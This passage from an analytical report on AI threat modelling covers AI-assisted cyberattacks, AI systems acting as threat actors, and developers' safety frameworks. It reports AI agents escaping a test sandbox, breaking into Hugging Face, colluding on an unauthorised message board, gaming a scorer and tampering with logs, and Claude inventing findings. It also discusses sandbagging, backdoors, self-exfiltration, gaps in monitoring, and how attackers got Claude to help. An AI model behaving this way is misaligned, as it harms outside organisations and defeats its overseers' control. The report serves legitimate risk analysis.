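Puzzles from hacking competitions are a less direct test of real-world hacking ability, because they are smaller than real systems and their designers make sure that a solution exists. NIST considers them more useful for comparing models. If a new model does worse on them than models that are already public, it is unlikely to be much better at finding real flaws. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can attack a large network guarded by people.

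NIST is more open to developers publishing threat models for cyberattacks than for chemical and biological misuse. It suggests that developers might share their full reasoning and estimates where possible, so that outside security experts can correct them. Attackers already know the common techniques, so a published threat model helps them less, unless it describes an unfixed flaw.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

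Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents an attack in which AI did most of the work. NIST's draft and DeepMind's framework had no such documented case to draw on. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

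People chose the targets and built the system that ran the campaign. To get round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their system split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It stopped for human approval before breaking in, before using stolen passwords to go further, and before the final decision about which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

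Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure is approximate because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and pattern of requests and could see only what happened through Claude. If it is close to right, NIST's method of scaling the baseline becomes very sensitive to errors in the share. The formula gives a 25% increase in attacks when AI does 20% of the work, but the same attackers could make five times as many attempts at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. Claude may also have done work that people would have skipped, in which case it saved less time than its share suggests.

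The campaign partly supports DeepMind's choice of costly stages. Claude did most of the reconnaissance, the second most costly stage in the expert survey, but the attackers avoided much of the cost of weaponization by relying mostly on free, publicly available security tools. A threat model that assumed an advanced group would build its own malware would have misidentified AI's contribution, which in this campaign was mainly to coordinate ordinary tools.

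The attackers also faced a problem that the seven stages don't include. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Someone had to check its work, so the main constraint shifted from finding people who could carry out an attack to finding people who could tell whether the AI had really done so.

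Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated. It shows that a capable group could do more with fewer people, but not whether a weak group could run attacks on this scale.

### The compromise of Mexican government agencies

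In February 2026 the Israeli security firm Gambit Security reported that someone had used AI to break into Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the user told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and worked out how to automate the data theft.

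Gambit's fuller account in April described a bigger operation. Early reports said it lasted about a month, but TechRadar dates it from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and puts the number of agencies at nine. The attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and AI generated and ran about three-quarters of the remote commands on victims' systems.

Live Science quotes Gambit's claim that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, while TechRadar attributes it to a single attacker. The case is a much stronger example of AI replacing a team if one person ran the operation.

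The best-documented part concerns a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped Gambit with the investigation, describes it in *AI in the Breach*. After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026, they told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server linking it to the systems that monitor and control equipment, recognised the server's importance, and looked for a way in. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

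| Task | Espionage campaign | Mexican water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | People | The attacker, but Claude proposed the control systems as a target |
| Getting the AI to help | People posed as security staff | The attacker told Claude to act as a hacker |
| Exploring the network | Claude | Claude |
| Writing and adapting tools | Claude, mostly around existing free tools | Claude, including a program of 17,000 lines |
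| Analysing what they took | Claude | GPT models, which also wrote it up in Spanish |
| Approving the next step | People, at set points | Not reported |

Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had intended to target industrial systems or knew much about them. Most threat models assume the actor chooses a target at the start, so an analyst who had classed this person as a data thief would have left water supplies out of the scenario. AI can widen what an attacker tries to do once inside, so a cyber threat model should include targets the attacker could reach as well as those they set out to attack.

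The techniques in the attack were well known, and Dragos says that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Claude changed the speed of the attack, improving its tools as it went and finishing in hours work that would normally take days or weeks. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it benefits if utilities worry about such attacks, but it also says that public fears of AI taking over infrastructure on its own go beyond anything it has observed.

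Both accounts depend on records that the attackers didn't mean to leave. Anthropic had its customers' conversations with Claude, and Gambit recovered a large collection of materials from the attacker in the Mexican case. A company that runs an AI model can therefore see parts of an attack that the victim can't. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Nobody would have comparable records of an attacker who ran a downloaded model on their own computers, so threat models based on known cases probably understate the use of downloaded models.

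### When expertise stops being scarce

Traditional cyber threat models assume that a lack of skill limits attacks. Many people might want to break into a ministry, but few know how, and those few can attack only a limited number at once. DeepMind's 2025 paper listed finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and sophisticated social engineering as stages that had restricted complex attacks to well-funded groups. Finding an unknown flaw could take an expert months.

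In November 2025 Anthropic cited tests in which AI models' cyber abilities had doubled in six months. By September 2026 it reported that the method used in the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. It also reported that anyone could download software with much of the same automation. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group that searched for flaws in security products were undergraduates.

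The students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is therefore better evidence that AI multiplies the output of people with some training than that it lets amateurs do the work of specialists. It still undermines a threat model that assumes only large, experienced teams can do such work.

Skill is also becoming less useful for telling attackers apart. Anthropic says its investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to work out who is behind it. NIST groups attackers partly by sophistication, so a developer who uses its groups might attribute an elaborate attack to a government when one person with an AI agent carried it out. Motive still separates the groups, because a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year will use the same model differently from a criminal who wants a ransom within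 days.

Threat models now need to list access to AI as a resource, alongside money and skill. Criminals now steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI services. They can sell a stolen key, or use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and look like the owner's activity. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed each time.

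That criminal's efforts suggest that records of past misuse go out of date quickly. All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Mythos or Fable models, which have extra safeguards against cyber misuse. The cases show what attackers did with the models they could get. If similar abilities become available with weaker safeguards, the next cases could look quite different. UK researchers published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model is too weak to help attackers, and any such argument needs to be checked again for each new model.

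Defenders also benefit from advances in AI, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed. A cyber threat model written now should date its estimates of the skill each step requires, and whether skill is still the bottleneck should be tested again when better AI models appear. The threat model should also include how fast defenders can respond. If an attack takes three hours and the victim's security team takes a day to react, a shortage of skilled attackers no longer gives the victim much extra time.

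### The four kinds of harm compared

In the table below, the weapons entries generalise from the pathways in the previous section, and the cyber row fits ordinary attacks better than rare ones such as a destructive worm.

| | Actor usually assumed | Limiting step | Observability | Repeatability | Distribution of harm | Ease of safe testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | One person or a small group with some training | Production, because of practical laboratory skill | Few past attacks; preparation can look like ordinary research | Low to moderate: agents can be regrown, but each attempt takes time and risks discovery | From almost nothing to an epidemic | Partial, using harmless proxy tasks |
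| Chemical | An organised group with money and premises | Production in quantity, then delivery | Few past attacks, but effects usually appear quickly | Low: each attack needs a new supply | Mostly people near the release | Partial, using written tests and safe substitutes |
| Nuclear | A state, or a group that gets material from one | Acquisition of fissile material | No terrorist attack to learn from; inspectors track much of the material | Very low | Very rare and catastrophic | Very limited outside government because of secrecy |
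| Cyber | Anyone from a lone criminal to a state | Varies with the target; increasingly access, checking results and making use of them | Many recorded attacks, though victims miss or conceal some | High: failed attempts are often cheap | Many small or moderate losses and a few very large ones | High on isolated networks, lower for manipulating people |

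## What changes when the AI system itself is the threat actor?

In the cyberattacks described above, people decided to attack, even when an AI system did most of the work. Developers also worry that an AI system could take a damaging action that neither its operators nor anyone else asked for. The nine components of a threat model still apply, but most of them need to be adapted.

| Component | When a person is the actor | When an AI system is the actor |
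|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or group | A particular model with its tools and memory, and the number of copies running |
| Intent | What they want and how far they will go | Propensity: how often the model takes harmful actions nobody requested, and in which circumstances |
| Resources | Skill, money, people, equipment, time | Affordances: the accounts, tools, permissions and computing it has where people use it |
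| Target and defences | A victim and its protections | Often the organisation that runs the AI, with its reviews and monitoring, plus anyone the AI can reach |
| Steps | From an intention to the harm | From an ordinary task to the harm, sometimes without a plan |
| Bottleneck | The step most people fail | An ability the model may lack, such as acting unnoticed |
| Size of harm | Loss from each success | The same, plus damage that appears only when a later model exploits it |
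| Access to the AI | Which model the actor can use | Who can change the model, copy it or shut it down |
| AI's marginal role | Compared with the same actor without AI | Compared with the same deployment run by people or by a weaker system |

A model's propensity is in one way easier to study than human intent, because a developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, but choosing the situation is difficult. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may behave differently if it has memory or tools, plays a role, or has reason to believe it is being tested. A single figure for how often a model misbehaves therefore means little without a description of the setting.

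The organisation that uses a model largely decides its affordances. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window can do much less by itself than the same model with permission to change a company's software. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's policy, lists the conditions for what Anthropic calls early-stage misalignment risk: people rely heavily on the AI system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company can reduce the first two by giving the system less work and less access, without changing the model.

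Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments in artificial scenarios, compares an AI system acting as a threat actor to an insider threat, a trusted employee who starts to work against the company. The comparison is useful because an insider has already passed most of the obstacles that stop an outsider. The remaining obstacle is that colleagues may notice. Unlike an employee, however, a model may run as thousands of copies within a company, and copies with the same training may all react to a situation in the same way.

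The baseline matters as much as it does for misuse, because people also make damaging mistakes and sometimes sabotage their employers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's programmers make 10,000 software changes a year and 2 of them cause serious damage. An AI system that makes 100,000 changes a year, with 1 in 10,000 causing serious damage, is twice as reliable per change but causes 10 damaging changes a year. Comparing only the rates would miss this increase.

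### Anthropic's autonomy threat model

The most elaborate published threat model with an AI system as the actor is probably the first autonomy threat model in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". It concerns an AI model with powerful affordances inside an organisation. The model uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a detailed summary on the forum LessWrong, lists its eight pathways:

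1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It deliberately undermines particular safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission and without anyone noticing.
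7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Several of these pathways end before anyone is hurt. A backdoor, for example, causes no harm until a later model uses it, so the size of the harm depends on a system that may not exist yet.

Anthropic, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles, and if it could plausibly influence the output, even if the output looks harmless. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably expose it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions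 narrow enough for testers to miss.

Anthropic then divides the risk into parts. It separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineers, and harm through the eight pathways from harm through any other route. For natural misalignment on the eight pathways, it considers known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. The risk from each is

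risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic rates the factors in words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
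| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Covered by the next entry | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Most of this table depends on Claim 1, which states that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The absence of visible sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage if Claim 1 is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false. Thezvi reports that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would also fail if Claim 1 were false.

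Claim 5 depends partly on a four-step argument about reversible threats other than sandbagging. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make many attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then act in time. If a model makes ten independent attempts and each has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance that none is caught is about 3%. But if every attempt exploits the same gap in monitoring, ten attempts are hardly more likely to lead to detection than one. thezvi doubts the argument because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out.

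Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk of harm through routes outside the eight pathways is low. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk, because an actor would struggle to insert it unnoticed and would seldom have a motive to. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the support for Claim 7 amounts to Anthropic having thought carefully and found no other important pathway. thezvi objects that having answers to eight listed problems is weak evidence that Anthropic could handle a ninth, because it designed its safeguards with the list in mind. The evidence would be stronger if the safeguards also worked against pathways their designers had not considered.

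Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July 2026 and only the models that existed then, including an unreleased one called Model 2, although it also discusses what those models could do to their successors. Anthropic acknowledges that sandbagging is hard to detect and that it might be wrong about covert capabilities. It also says it had not reviewed the transcripts of a UK AI Security Institute incident that involved its Mythos 5 model. The scenario excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 included them among the possible causes of harm.

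The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was reasonable, because Anthropic's own models had hacked real websites in three of those tests, and the company found out only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

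### Google DeepMind's scheming case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind took a different approach in 2025 with a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developer's argument has two premises:

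- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what situation it is in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as tests on proxy tasks show.

If both premises hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. Google DeepMind therefore didn't have to show that the model was well behaved, which is much harder to prove.

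*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined the safety case. They praised its clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but found little support for its first premise. The evidence that an AI would need top human-level stealth was a short analogy: ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies to support the analogy. The sources cited on situational awareness supported only the weaker claim that it is relevant to safety and comes in degrees.

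The reviewers also drew up their own pathways, which assume neither ability. On "harm-materialisation" pathways, the model causes the damage directly, through a misaligned action or because people have let it operate in unsafe conditions. On "precursor" pathways, the current model weakens the company's safety work and a later model exploits the weakness. The current model could do this deliberately, or staff could gradually rely too much on AI and stop checking its work. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment.

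They support this with two accidents caused by people. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth, when someone with access to a sensitive system made a bad change and the usual checks failed.

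These examples are good evidence against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, though only CrowdStrike's losses exceed the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that its safety case was never meant to cover mistakes, but the reviewers found the scope unclear on that point. Even if it doesn't cover them, a misaligned model could make a damaging change that looks like a mistake. Getting one such change past a reviewer would take some stealth, but perhaps far less than a top human saboteur has.

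A missing pathway weakens this kind of argument more than it weakens most threat models. If an analyst adds up the risk from several pathways and forgets one, the total is too low but the rest of the analysis still holds. Google DeepMind's argument works by elimination, so one credible pathway that needs neither ability would invalidate its conclusion. If the chance of severe harm in a year were 0.1% through scheming and 1% through unreliability, perfect evidence that the model can't scheme would lower the total only from about 1.1% to 1%.

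The review raises two further problems that any writer of a threat model with an AI actor will face. The first is defining the actor. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in the safety case included its memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research group or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An affordance entry would have answered both questions. The second is judging how long the safety argument will hold. Situational awareness makes a product more useful, so a developer whose safety case relies on the model lacking it is also working to develop it. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which observations would invalidate it.

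### Rogue replication as an example written in steps

The pathway in which a model escapes and operates by itself has its own threat model, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published in 2024. In METR's rogue replication threat model, the harm comes from a growing population of AI agents that no human controls. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. A model gets out of its developer's control, through theft, open release or its own escape.
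2. Copies of it get money or other resources, for example through fraud.
3. They use these to obtain computing power and run more copies.
4. They avoid attempts to shut them down.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious damage.

Writing the pathway this way makes it possible to look for evidence on each step separately. It also makes explicit that a copy must earn more than it costs to run, a condition that the general phrase "loss of control" hides. In an invented example, a copy costs $1,000 a month in computing and earns $1,500, so the population can grow by half each month and one copy becomes about 130 in a year. If each copy earns only $900, the population shrinks. Police and cloud companies can therefore limit the population by freezing or closing accounts, even if they don't find every copy.

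Evidence since 2024 bears more on some steps than on others. Attackers' use of stolen AI keys suggests that copies of an AI system might not need to buy all their computing. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, AI agents took over accounts on other online services without being instructed to. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, reports that they took over four such accounts using credentials they had found publicly exposed (OpenAI, 2026). The agents gained only small resources this way, using one account as a relay and another to store data.

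OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying its own weights or earning money, so the breach provides little evidence about whether a population of agents could support itself. Anthropic expects that it would catch and contain an escape by its current models. thezvi finds that unconvincing and sees no reason to assume the damage would be small if Model 2 got out. The weakest part of the replication model may now be the motive, since it describes agents that keep themselves going, while the agents in the breach were trying to do well on a test.

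### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. To see their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The test prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers.

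Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days in total at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack.

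In July OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and stole its solutions to cheat. METR later found that the main apparent motive was instead to understand how the program that scored the answers worked. The agents already had a way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they developed a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

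If the agents had been looking only for the answers, OpenAI could have removed the incentive by storing the answers out of their reach or using problems without stored solutions. But agents trying to find out how their work will be marked would still have a reason to look for the scorer's code, and almost every automated test has a scorer.

Any claim about the agents' motives is an inference from what they wrote. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigators also worked on terms set by OpenAI, which could redact the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for the restrictions. The same discussion includes the reasoning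 of an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

Published threat models had described parts of this actor, but it is hard to find one that traced its path to the harm. The best-developed cyber threat models assume that a person chooses the victim. Google DeepMind's scheming case concerned a model with hidden aims of its own and the stealth of a top human. These agents were pursuing the score they had been given, and security staff at both OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity. The breach shows that a model can do real damage to an outside organisation without hidden aims or that degree of stealth. It doesn't refute Google DeepMind's premise, because nobody has shown that it caused severe harm as the reviewers defined it.

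Anthropic's threat model partly fits the breach. The computation behind the attack counts as misaligned under Anthropic's definition because a reasonable person would find it clearly objectionable, but none of the eight pathways describes the attack well. The unauthorised message board resembles the pathway in which a model keeps running inside a company without permission, but the agents did not target safety research, a government or a rival's research programme. thezvi notes that most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental and included a corrupted training process, which could affect later models as much as deliberate sabotage would. The list of pathways predates the breach, so the breach is the kind of outside check that Claim 7 needs, and the list did poorly on it. The breach made Anthropic less confident in part of Claim 3.

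Two earlier documents came closer. Anthropic recorded in an April 2026 risk update that its Mythos Preview model had taken misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but judged that this did not add significant risk. The same month, the Institute for Security and Technology urged policymakers, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, to ask what a very capable model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced constraints. That accurately describes the conditions in July. But the question is about the actor, and a developer would still have needed to write out the steps and the possible victims.

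A threat model for this actor would describe many copies of a capable model working on a hard, automatically scored task. It would estimate propensity as how often the copies try to raise their score by means outside the task. The target is whoever holds information about the scoring, and the bottleneck is getting access to anything outside the test. A suitable baseline is a team of human security testers doing the same exercise. They would also look for shortcuts, but most would know they could be fired or jailed for breaking into an uninvolved company.

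*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes harm caused by a model's competence from harm caused by its failures, and harm from one agent from harm that arises when several interact. The breach involved all of these, since the agents hacked skilfully, failed to stay within their task, and helped one another. A developer that tested one copy at a time would have missed the message board.

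### Estimating propensity or assuming the worst

Developers differ in whether they estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. Google DeepMind does not do so in its safety case. It allows that the model might have bad aims and argues that the model could not act on them successfully. Since a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic has considered both what its models can do and what they tend to do, and the August 2026 report includes the probability of misalignment as a factor.

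The main argument for assuming the worst is that measurements of propensity are least reliable when the danger is greatest. A deceptive model has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test. thezvi points out that the "context" in context-dependent misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case a dangerous model would still produce good test results.

Testing can miss rare harmful behaviour even when the model is honest. If 10,000 independent test runs show no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. A model that handles ten million tasks could then act harmfully up to about 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. In the breach, 700 of about 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, but those agents could read each other's messages during one difficult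 test, so 58% is not a good estimate for a model answering customers' emails.

Estimating a model's propensity to cause harm matters more as models improve, because developers eventually can't argue that a model is unable to cause it. Once a model has situational awareness and can act unnoticed, a developer who assumes the worst has to rely on safeguards alone or stop using the model. As with human actors, assuming the worst also doesn't help developers set priorities, because they would treat a model that has often tampered with its tests the same as one that never has. Companies that run models for millions of users need to know which behaviours are common, and ordinary testing works fairly well for this because frequent misbehaviour shows up.

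Incidents provide evidence that tests can't, if outsiders can study them properly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including whether agents deceived people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. That last finding would help predict how other models with similar training might behave. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

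When harm would be irreversible, assuming the worst about a model's aims is the safer choice, as it is with human actors. But a developer still has to decide which worst case to assume. Google DeepMind chose a patient schemer that needs to stay hidden. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hurry and left a large written record, and OpenAI would have learned little about them from a test for stealth. A developer could test for both kinds of actor by checking whether a model can hide sabotage from a reviewer, and by giving many copies a hard task and watching what they do to get a better score.

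## How do AI developers describe their threat models?

AI developers' published threat models are often only a sentence or two long, and they usually appear in a safety framework as the description of a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI expects this help to make attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent.

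This covers the actor, the baseline, the AI's marginal role and, loosely, the harm. It leaves out the actor's money and time, the steps and the bottleneck. OpenAI may have more detail internally, since it says it maintains a threat model for each category it tracks and that its Safety Advisory Group approves them. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and describes its thresholds in much the same way.

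### Seven frameworks compared

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. Two surveys cover all twelve. Zhang extracted the descriptions of threat actors from the frameworks in force on 21 April 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria.

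The table below compares seven of the developers. The entries on actors come mostly from Zhang, and those on scenarios and harm mostly from Stelling and colleagues, who rated earlier versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI documents. "Less explicit" marks developers that scored below 50% on how clearly they describe the harm they won't accept.

| Developer | Version | Actors: chemical and biological weapons | Actors: cyberattacks | Published scenario or steps | Size of harm |
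|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | "Unilateral actors"; small organisations | None | Defined twice, at different sizes |
| Anthropic | 3.1, April 2026 | People with a basic technical background; expert-backed teams for novel weapons | None | In separate Risk Reports | Less explicit |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 (actors from 3.0) | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states | None | "Severe harm", undefined |
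| Meta | 2.0, April 2026 | From small, low-skilled cells to well-resourced expert groups | Only a comparison with expert teams | One scenario per outcome | A list of catastrophic outcomes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | People with a science education; PhD-level experts | From low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts | None | Less explicit |
| Amazon | February 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject | Actors with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | None | Less explicit |
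| xAI | December 2025 | None | None | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, for misuse |

Meta comes closest to filling every column. xAI described the steps without saying who would take them, while Microsoft describes several kinds of actor but not what they would do. A reader would need to know both the actor and the steps to judge whether AI help at a particular step matters to a particular person.

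### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm above OpenAI's definition of "severe".
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
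5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

The fake invoices described earlier would fail most of these criteria. Thieves sent fake invoices long before chatbots, no single group would do enough damage, and a bank can sometimes recall the money. The categories that meet the criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced the criteria. The first criterion, like the Frontier Model Forum's request for a credible pathway, doesn't include a test for what counts as plausible.

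OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must then also be in place during development.

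OpenAI has five "research categories" for dangers that fail a criterion but still worry the company. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the criteria limit the framework to specific, named and measurable dangers. Poorly understood dangers are the least likely to have a finished threat model or a good test, so the criteria can exclude a danger because it is poorly understood, even though that is why it is worrying.

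The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of this objection. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had defined long-range autonomy in its framework as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the entry on cyber risk, it also warned that models able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could weaken its control over every other risk. The framework therefore described much of the attacker and how it escaped. However, OpenAI treated long-range autonomy as a research topic, and the possible targets it named were its own infrastructure and military and industrial systems, not a company that happened to hold material about a test.

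Developers sometimes change which risks their frameworks cover, as OpenAI has done with manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in the May 2026 document, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it. The company argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release.

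### Two sizes of severe harm

The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The older threshold is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. An AI-enabled cyberattack that cost $5 billion would therefore meet the company's newer definition of severe harm but not its older one.

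OpenAI says that the newer document follows the law, while the older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, reflects the company's own approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophe differently. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" in its announcement of the newer document. Each definition suits its purpose, but readers need to check which one OpenAI is using when it says that a model poses no severe risk.

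The thresholds hardly changed when OpenAI lowered the definition. The middle tier for weapons in the newer document repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline, and the top tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the Critical thresholds. The middle cyber tier differs slightly because it specifies help to "small organizations". If the size of the harm had determined the thresholds, a far lower definition should have lowered them too. The same threshold could suit both definitions for biological weapons, since a known biological weapon might exceed both. That explanation is less convincing for cyberattacks, since many could cost more than $1 billion but far less than $100 billion.

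### The announced rewrite of OpenAI's framework

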